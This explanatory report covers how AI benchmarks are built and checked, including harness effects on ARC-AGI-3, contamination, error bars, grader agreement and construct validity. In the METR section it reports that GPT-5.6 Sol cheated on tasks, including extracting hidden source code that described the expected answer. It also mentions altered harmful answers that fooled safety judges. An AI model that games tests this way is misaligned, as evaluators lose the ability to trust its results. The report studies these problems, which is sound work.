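Both scores are for a model with a harness, because a language model can't play a game without one. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players remember what they were just thinking. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, although it may favour those that are good at taking notes.

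The worst mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. When Astra came out, many reports, including one by the technology news site TNW, compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that these scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

The harness can also mislead evaluators about why a model failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on an ARC Prize analysis of 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. OpenAI's experiment suggests that lost memory could have caused some of what looked like bad reasoning. But the experiment used a newer model, so its results don't establish how many of the 160 runs failed for this reason.

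### High scores without learning

A system can also do well on these games without learning much. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) built a program that maps the screens it has visited and systematically tries the available actions. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of the test and easily beat the language models of the time.

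Counting actions as well as completed levels is useful because a program that tries everything will eventually solve many levels, but it usually needs far more actions than a person who has understood the game. Astra's result on the Provider Adapter is hard to explain as trial and error, because Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, makes a stronger criticism, claiming that trivial strategies are enough for all 25 public games and that a single blind action is enough for ten of them. This is hard to reconcile with the scores, since random play scored zero in Liew's own tests and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness. So the trivial strategies can't be completing whole games efficiently, which is what the official score rewards. Liew doesn't extend the claim to the hidden games and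 considers them the only genuine test.

### A new item is not a new kind of task

Hiding a puzzle prevents a developer from training a model on that puzzle, but the developer can still train it on thousands of similar ones. Likewise, a student who has worked through fifty past exam papers hasn't seen this year's questions but knows what kind to expect. In Chollet's terms, the past papers add to the student's experience (E), but the exam mark doesn't show how much they add.

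There is some evidence that language models have had practice on the grid puzzles. Evaluators usually give them the grids as digits, each standing for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of an ARC Prize analysis, reports that models used the correct colours without having been told them. These models have very probably seen ARC material in training. That material could have been the public puzzles alone, so the finding isn't evidence that any hidden puzzle leaked.

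Specialised systems also do surprisingly well. The 2025 competition winners fine-tuned a model with about four billion parameters, which then beat far larger models on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. Their program searches for rules using hand-written pattern detectors and costs a small fraction of a cent per puzzle.

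These systems work out rules for puzzles they haven't seen, but few people would expect them to learn bookkeeping or French. This supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

A new format gives better evidence of performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, and ARC-AGI-3 was the first major change of format since 2019. But a format becomes less new as developers train on similar tasks. They have had time to do so, because ARC Prize released a preview in July 2025 and has published 25 games that anyone can play.

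### How evaluators check for contamination

The broader problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. Evaluators commonly use four defences against it, each of which can miss some cases.

The first method is to keep the test items hidden. This works best when the model runs on the evaluator's own computers, as in the ARC Prize competition. To test a commercial model, the evaluator normally has to send the items to the company's servers and trust the company not to keep them for training. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. La Malfa and colleagues could find the faulty answer keys in Natural Plan only because they could read the items.

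A drop in scores after a benchmark switches to hidden items may suggest contamination, but it can have other causes. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a Czech news report in Hospodářské noviny, describes such a switch in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking of models. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. However, many of the new tasks were deliberately ambiguous as well as secret, so the models may have struggled with the ambiguity.

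Evaluators can also write new test items after a model's training data ends, or have a program generate them at random, as Corrêa and colleagues did for planning. A new item can't have been in the training data, but it may closely resemble items that were. OpenAI cites a run in which Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Sol couldn't have memorised the game itself, but it could have drawn on what people had written about the first *Slay the Spire*.

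Marker strings, often called canary strings, are long random sequences that benchmark creators put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files before training. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have trained on the test questions, because models don't memorise everything in their training data, and people often copy questions into articles or forums without the marker.

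The last method is to alter known items and see whether the score falls. For a grid puzzle, an evaluator could swap the colours or rotate the grids. As with the renamed planning problems, a fall may mean only that the change made the puzzle harder. A steady score is reassuring only if the developer didn't also train on altered copies, and a developer can easily make many of these by recolouring and rotating a single training puzzle.

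*PotARCin* (2026) takes this idea further for ARC-AGI-1 by testing whether a model can reuse the rule it has inferred in closely related applications, as well as produce the output grid. In the invented puzzle above, for instance, an evaluator might ask which of several new grids follow the "keep the largest shape" rule. A model that had learned the rule should be able to do this easily.

All four methods mainly target particular items. To find out how much practice a model has had with a *kind* of task, an evaluator would need to know what was in its training data, which AI companies rarely publish.

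### Two explanations for the rapid rise

One explanation is that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar things in general. Astra's behaviour in the games supports this. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, tracked objects and unfinished plans, and, on the Provider Adapter, used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A stored solution to one game would not have told it what the controls did in another. According to Faisal, the competition organisers see the same abilities behind recent AI work on open mathematical problems, though solving both kinds of problem doesn't prove that a common ability is responsible.

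The other explanation for the rise in scores on the grid puzzles is that AI companies trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* gives this explanation. One high-scoring system, by the company Poetiq, had a language model write, run and correct a small program for each puzzle. Poetiq called the solver specialised but said the larger system behind it was meant for general use.

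Scores collapsed when ARC-AGI-3 appeared, which seems to favour the second explanation, since a general ability to learn should have carried over from grids to games. But OpenAI's experiment weakens this argument, because if the standard harness masked some of the models' ability, more of it may have carried over than their scores suggested.

Both explanations can be true. Practice on hundreds of varied games could teach a model habits that help with any new game, such as testing one control at a time and writing down what it does. That would be a real ability to learn, but it would still be unclear how far it extends. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and their mechanics involve no chance. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

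It would be more informative to test existing models on a new format before their developers can train for it, with the models' usual memory features switched on. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. High scores on the day of release would be much better evidence of general learning than the same scores a year later.

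## How reliable are the scores?

A benchmark score would probably change if the evaluator chose other items, ran the model again, reworded the prompts or used different graders. Statisticians have methods for estimating the random error from each of these sources, but only 16.0% of the 445 benchmark papers in the review described at the start used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Such checks show that some models' scores are too close to tell which model is better.

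### Error from the choice of items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole set, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* right-or-wrong items correct, then

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

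An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true figure in about 95% of such tests.

On the 360 planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 (68.1%) and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234 (65.0%). Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the two had attempted separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be

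√(2.46² + 2.51²) ≈ 3.5 points

The gap is 3.1 points, which is less than one standard error. Its 95% interval runs from −3.8 to +9.9 points, so the data are compatible with either solver being better.

### Paired comparisons

Gemini and Scorpion Maidu actually attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection would probably have lowered both scores. A paired comparison takes this into account by computing the difference *d* between the two solvers on each task:

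SE(paired) = √(variance of *d* / *n*)

Here *d* is 1 if only Gemini solved the task, −1 if only Scorpion Maidu did, and 0 if both solved it or both failed. The more often their results match, the smaller the standard error. If Gemini had solved all of Scorpion Maidu's 234 tasks plus 11 more, the standard error would be only 0.9 points, and the gap would be convincing.

The results for each domain rule this out. Gemini led by a total of 45 tasks in four domains and trailed by a total of 34 in the other four, so the two solvers' results must differ on at least 79 tasks. The paired standard error is therefore at least 2.5 points, which makes the gap at most about 1.2 standard errors. Calculating the standard error exactly would require both solvers' results on every task.

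Miller also gives a formula for the number of items a test needs. In his example, detecting a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 969 items, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. Under the example's own assumptions, however, the variance of the differences should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which lowers the answer to about 730. The example also assumes no variation between runs. With one sampled answer per item from each model, and the amount of variation Miller uses elsewhere, the formula gives about 3,600. Either way, 360 tasks are too few to reliably detect a gap this small.

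### Items that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that the evaluator drew each item independently. Many tests have groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. One misreading of the passage may make all the answers wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

A clustered standard error allows for this. For a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts the average difference from every *d*, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, and computes

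SE(clustered) = √(sum of the squared totals) / *n*

When Miller accounted for clustering in real scores on DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems translated into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

If the tasks are grouped by the eight planning domains, the standard error of Gemini's 3.1-point lead is about 9 points, because the difference between the models ranged from Gemini solving 21 more tasks in Childsnack to 15 fewer in Rovers.

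The paired error without clustering is roughly right for claims about new tasks from the same eight domains. For claims about planning domains in general, the clustered error of 9 points is more suitable because it allows for the choice of domains. It is still a rough estimate, since the clustered formula works best with many groups, and Corrêa and colleagues didn't draw their domains at random.

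### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, warns that the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Gemini attempted each planning task only once, so nobody knows how much its total would vary between runs.

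Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item) / *n*

The variance between items reflects how much their difficulty differs. The variance within an item comes from the model's varying answers, and averaging over *K* runs divides it by *K*. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and six runs by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third is variance between items.

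Miller advises against setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. At that setting, the model would always be right on a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. In his example, the variance of a single run stays the same, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, which extra runs can't reduce.

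An evaluator can measure the effect of prompt wording by writing several paraphrases of each item and comparing the scores. The paraphrases must ask for the same thing and give the same amount of help. If a prompt also demonstrates a search method, as one did in the 8-puzzle study, a higher score with that prompt isn't random error, because the model received extra information.

Paraphrases of one question also form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates error by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5.

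### Internal consistency

Internal consistency is how far the items in a test, or its sections, rank the test-takers in the same way. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a test with *k* parts:

α = (*k*/(*k* − 1)) × (1 − (sum of the variances of the parts) / (variance of the total score))

Each variance is calculated across test-takers. If scores on the parts are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the parts' variances, and alpha is 0. If the same test-takers do well on every part, the total scores vary more and alpha approaches 1.

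Alpha is about −0.03 when the eight planning domains are treated as parts of the test and Scorpion Maidu, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the test-takers. Three solvers are far too few for a precise estimate, but alpha is low because Scorpion Maidu, the classical planner, does best in Miconic and Rovers, while the language models do best in Childsnack and Spanner.

Adding GPT-3.5, which solved no tasks, raises alpha to 0.97. Alpha rises because GPT-3.5 ranks last in every domain, not because the domains changed. A high alpha from a mix of very weak and very strong models therefore doesn't show that a test can reliably rank the strong ones.

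### When two graders disagree

Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 expressions as novel, and 5 of these are the same.

| | Rater B: novel | Rater B: not novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: novel** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A: not novel** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 expressions out of 100, but mostly because they both left most expressions unmarked. Even if each had picked 10 at random, they would be expected to agree on 82%: 1% that both marked (0.1 × 0.1) and 81% that neither did (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with this chance agreement *P*ₑ:

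κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

So the raters achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. This example resembles the study covered earlier, in which professional writers marked only 7% of expressions as novel.

Kappa depends on how common each label is. If both raters had marked half of the expressions as novel and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Comparing the kappas of two tests can therefore mislead if novelty is rare in one and common in the other.

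Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who sort every item into categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, missing ratings and numerical scales:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, the evaluator can count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. For the two raters above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. (It is a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha.)

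There is no natural cutoff for good agreement. A kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale, but Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that this scale has no special authority in AI evaluation. He recommends a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a company may deploy a system. The two raters' agreement would fall short of both thresholds.

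Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He selected the papers by hand to cover particular problems, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

### Language models as graders

An LLM judge can give the same plan different grades. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same plans three times, the highest and lowest success rates for meeting planning were 12 points apart. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% on this task on its own and 81.3% inside a system that also used a classical planner. The range across three gradings is larger than the typical error, but the 4-point difference is still too small to show which method is better.

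The judge was much more consistent on three sets of planning problems where the combined system's success rate was 100%, giving the same success rate every time. A judge's reliability on easy cases therefore doesn't show how reliable it will be on harder ones.

Averaging several gradings reduces random variation but not systematic bias. For example, many judges favour an answer because of its length or its position in a list, and repeating the grading in the same order does not remove the position bias. Evaluators can reduce position bias by presenting the answers in both orders, but a preference for long answers is harder to correct.

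Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable* that researchers adopted LLM judges before checking them properly. They cite a study in which simple changes to harmful answers led safety judges to classify up to 100% of those answers as harmless. The changes were deliberate attempts to fool the judges, so the figure doesn't measure how often judges fail in ordinary use.

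Their criticism of how researchers check judges applies more widely. Researchers often validate a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings from SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. The human raters compared five summaries at a time and rated them from 1 to 5. In some later studies, researchers asked LLM judges to score one summary at a time, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or gave no definition of "fluency". These judges were doing a different task from the human raters, so it is unclear what a correlation between their scores means. The human ratings may also be unreliable.

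Other evidence favors LLM judges. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that several studies found correlations between LLM judges and people, and that asking a judge to explain its reasoning can improve these correlations. In the GENIE study of stories, the judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Caban and three language models from different companies independently coded the papers in his survey. Their agreement on whether a paper reported a chance-corrected statistic reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834, above his strictest threshold.

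The raters agreed less about whether each paper had used a suitable statistic. Depending on the rater, the share judged not to have done so ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The human experts who reviewed 445 benchmark papers also agreed less on questions of judgement than on factual ones. LLM judges can be reliable enough for well-defined questions, but evaluators need to measure how well the judges agree on each new question.

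### Dividing the error among its sources

A kappa measures only agreement between graders, and a standard error based on one run doesn't separate error due to the items from error due to the run. Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, estimates several sources of error together. The evaluator has several judges grade several models on the same items, then splits the variance of the scores by source.

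Suppose the purpose is to rank the models. An item that is equally hard for all of them doesn't affect the ranking, and neither does a judge who is equally strict with all of them. The errors that matter are an item that happens to suit one model, a judge who favours one model, and whatever variation remains. If *σ*²(mi), *σ*²(mj) and *σ*²(rest) are the variances from these, then with *I* items and *J* judges:

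error variance = *σ*²(mi)/*I* + *σ*²(mj)/*J* + *σ*²(rest)/(*I* × *J*)

The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between the models:

G = *σ*²(models) / (*σ*²(models) + error variance)

This example uses invented values of 40 for the models, 400 for items that suit a model, 10 for judges who favour a model, and 800 for the rest.

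| Design | Gradings per model | Error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 judge | 100 | 4 + 10 + 8 = 22 | 0.65 |
| 200 items, 1 judge | 200 | 2 + 10 + 4 = 16 | 0.71 |
| 100 items, 2 judges | 200 | 4 + 5 + 4 = 13 | 0.75 |

Adding a second judge takes as many gradings as doubling the number of items, but in this case it improves reliability more. An evaluator who had measured only the error from the items would probably have added more items. The same analysis can include runs and prompt wordings. The estimates will be poor if the study includes only two or three judges or wordings, and the method can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

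### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, produces one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may not take two hours.

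METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Most task lengths are averages of the times of people who succeeded at the task. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

The horizon is the task length *t* at which the probability of success *p* is 50%. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so using different tasks matters more here than repeating runs.

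METR's test had 228 tasks for most of 2026, but few of them help to estimate a strong model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that these tasks add almost no information, since the model also passed 94% on tasks of roughly 16 minutes to an hour. Only five tasks run 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

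When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the scoring rule made an even bigger difference. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
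| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval in the middle row. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from how cheating is counted, not from random error, so more runs wouldn't close it. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who needs an honest solution, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so changing the wording could also change the standard estimate.

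The human times are uncertain too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the tasks had no valid human measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that doubles every horizon, for example, doesn't affect the growth rate. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, unless the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones.

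In November 2026, METR published an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for strong models, but open-ended tasks bring back disagreement between graders.

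### Consistent but wrong

A perfectly reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Caban cites a study of agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Because such an agent behaves the same way on every run, a fixed scoring program would give it 38% every time. Two graders who applied the same rule would agree completely, for a kappa of 1. More tasks of the same kind would shrink the standard error, but they wouldn't make the score a better measure of the ability to book flights.

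## How is a score checked against the ability it is meant to measure?

No language model has a known amount of planning ability to check a score against, so evaluators have to check planning scores indirectly. They look at what the test items contain, which other scores the planning score correlates with, what it predicts, and whether the answers form the pattern that the definition of planning implies. Planning tests have some evidence of most of these kinds, though much of it comes from small models. For novelty tests, the evidence is mainly comparisons with people's ratings, which have problems of their own.

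### Five kinds of evidence

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what testers should investigate before they publish a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explains the reasoning. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something useful, and then predictive evidence is enough. Testers need to investigate construct validity when they care about the ability itself and have no fully adequate measure of it to compare the test with. This applies to anyone who uses Blocksworld to make claims about planning in general.

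| Kind of evidence | What evaluators check | What would count against a planning test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items represent the ability as defined | Many items have wrong answer keys, or need no choice between actions |
| Convergent | Whether the score agrees with other measures of the same ability | Models that do well on it do badly on a second planning test |
| Discriminant | Whether the score differs from measures of other abilities | It agrees with a trivia score as closely as with another planning score |
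| Predictive | Whether the score forecasts performance outside the test | High scorers complete no more real projects than low scorers |
| Internal structure | Whether the answers fit together as the definition implies | The definition assumes one ability, but two groups of items rank the models differently |

### A content check that failed

To establish content validity, a tester defines the full range of relevant tasks and samples from it systematically. Even a good sample is of little use if the scoring rule marks correct answers wrong. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, which was a leading test of programming ability for a long time. Each of its 500 items is a real problem from an open-source software project. The model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works.

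In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 benchmark items that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 items, or about 16% of the benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 items, because a faulty test is one reason models keep failing an item.

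The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that solves a problem correctly in its own way can fail a faulty test, while one that remembers the project's original fix will pass it, so the score on those items can reward memory over programming skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

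### A network of expected relations

Convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence all concern how a score relates to other variables. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition.

More results help to decide between these explanations. Suppose the test correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which should be related to ambition. Anxiety then becomes the better explanation, although no single result proves it.

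Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of expected relations a nomological network. Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, traces the word to the Greek for "lawful". *The Measurement Revolution?* compares the method to narrowing down an unknown quantity with several conditions, each of which rules out some candidates. A network for planning ability might include these expectations:

- Renaming the objects in a problem should hardly change a model's score, since the plan stays the same.
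- Scores should fall as the solver has to compare more alternatives.
- Scores on two kinds of planning problem should agree more closely than either agrees with a score for recalling facts.
- Among models with the same tools and knowledge, the better planners should finish more real tasks.

The best model in the study by Corrêa and colleagues came close to meeting the first expectation. The third expectation seems less likely to hold, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved many of the competition tasks but almost none of the sliding-tile puzzles.

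Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct. Here, "planning" may cover several abilities that don't always occur together.

The comparison measure can also be worse than the test. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what they felt. Once thermometers proved more consistent than touch and fitted a successful theory of heat, disagreement with touch was no longer a reason to reject them. Novelty metrics are still at the first stage, where evaluators check them against expert ratings, but ratings of the same research ideas changed after people carried the ideas out. A low correlation with such ratings is therefore a problem for the metric only if the ratings measure novelty well.

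AI researchers can't simply copy psychologists' practice. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with these networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Planning and novelty, each measured twice

Two scores can agree because they measure the same ability or because they use the same method. To tell these causes apart, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

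They found that scores often depended more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may have been reporting mostly how much they liked each child.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose 100 models each write plans for a series of unusual events. A program scores every plan for validity and for novelty of wording, and experts rate the same plans for planning quality and for novelty.

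| | Planning, automatic | Novelty, automatic | Planning, expert | Novelty, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning, automatic** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Novelty, automatic** | 0.55 | (0.92) | | |
| **Planning, expert** | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| **Novelty, expert** | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.62 | (0.70) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske compare the other values in four ways:

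1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. They do, at 0.30 for planning and 0.25 for novelty.
2. Those two values should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. They do, since these are 0.15 and 0.12.
3. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They don't. The two automatic scores correlate at 0.55 and the two expert ratings at 0.62.
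4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Checking this takes at least three traits, because two traits have only one relationship between them.

The third comparison undermines the measures, because a model's automatic planning score predicts its automatic *novelty* score better than it predicts experts' ratings of its planning. The program might give zero on both scales to any plan in the wrong format, and the experts might rate fluent writing higher on both scales. If the 0.30 and 0.25 were swapped with the 0.55 and 0.62, the table would be good evidence for the measures.

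Unreliable ratings don't explain the result. Random error lowers correlations, and a standard correction divides each one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For planning, that gives

0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 0.37

The same correction raises the correlation between the two expert ratings from 0.62 to 0.86, so with random error removed, the two ratings measure nearly the same thing.

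Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). Agreement between two runs of one LLM judge is evidence of reliability. Agreement between judges from two companies is somewhat better evidence of validity, but both judges may be biased toward long or fluent answers. Agreement between an LLM judge and a plan validator would be much stronger evidence of validity.

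Psychologists still use this approach. Marsh et al. describe an extended version that correlates estimated traits instead of raw scores. Applying the approach to language models is difficult in practice because a useful table needs dozens of models that differ in more than size.

### From right and wrong answers to an estimated ability

Checking internal structure means finding how many abilities are needed to explain which AI models answer which items correctly. The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together.

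In the simplest version, a model with ability *θ* answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of succeeding on an item of difficulty 1, 73% on one of difficulty 0, and 12% on one of difficulty 3.

Test-takers can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, so Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from a version with three parameters for each item:

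*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, and *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a four-option question has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly.

Guessing can make an ability look much stronger than it is. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* compares open-ended questions with yes-or-no versions. When asked to write out their reasoning, models got 63% of the yes-or-no questions about unreachable actions right, but only 2.8% of the open-ended ones. A model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer would score 63% if it knew the answer about 26% of the time. The remaining gap between 26% and 2.8% probably arises because checking a suggested answer is easier than finding one.

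Item response theory can also reveal items that are unfair to some test-takers. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes differential item functioning, in which an item unintentionally gives one group an advantage. The trip-planning items in Natural Plan may be an example, because they penalise one way of counting travel days.

### Two abilities in ACPBench Hard

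The study of LLM planning that compares these question formats is also the most detailed analysis of a planning test's internal structure. A team at Monash University analysed answers to the 1,040 items of ACPBench Hard, 130 for each of its eight subtasks. Models from three open families, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite, answered directly, after writing out their reasoning, or while keeping notes in files. The team treated each combination of model and way of answering as a separate test-taker.

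They compared explanations with one to four abilities, combined in either of two ways. In a compensatory model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another:

*P* = *σ*(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂ − *d*)

where *d* is the item's difficulty and *σ*(*x*) is short for 1/(1 + e^−*x*). In a noncompensatory model, each ability has its own chance of success, and the model needs both to succeed:

*P* = *σ*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × *σ*(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

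Suppose a model scores 3 on the first ability and −2 on the second, and all the difficulties are 0. The compensatory formula gives it a 73% chance of success, and the noncompensatory formula gives it 11%. The compensatory formula is like an exam in which a good essay can make up for a bad translation, while the noncompensatory one is like an exam in which candidates must pass both papers.

The team chose the noncompensatory model with two abilities. The first, which they named operational reasoning, covers working out which actions are possible, what each action changes, and where a faulty plan first breaks. The second, structural enumeration, covers working out what can ever become true or possible and which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. The remaining two subtasks, choosing the next action and removing unnecessary steps, didn't clearly belong to either.

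Larger models did much better on operational reasoning but hardly any better on structural enumeration. In a regression, the coefficients for model size were 4.34 and 0.07, respectively. Writing out the reasoning also improved only operational reasoning.

On 800 items, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% when it answered directly, 53.6% when it kept notes in files, and 62.0% when it reasoned in writing without files. Difficulty keeping track of the search therefore can't be the whole problem, unless managing the files created as much work as it saved.

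### One ability, two or four?

The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than it first appears. The team used three criteria to choose between the models, and the criteria don't all select the same one once the sample size is counted in the usual way.

Two of the criteria reward a close fit to the data and penalise extra parameters. With *d* parameters, *n* observations and a maximum likelihood *L* (a measure of how well the model fits), they are

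AIC = 2*d* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *d* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

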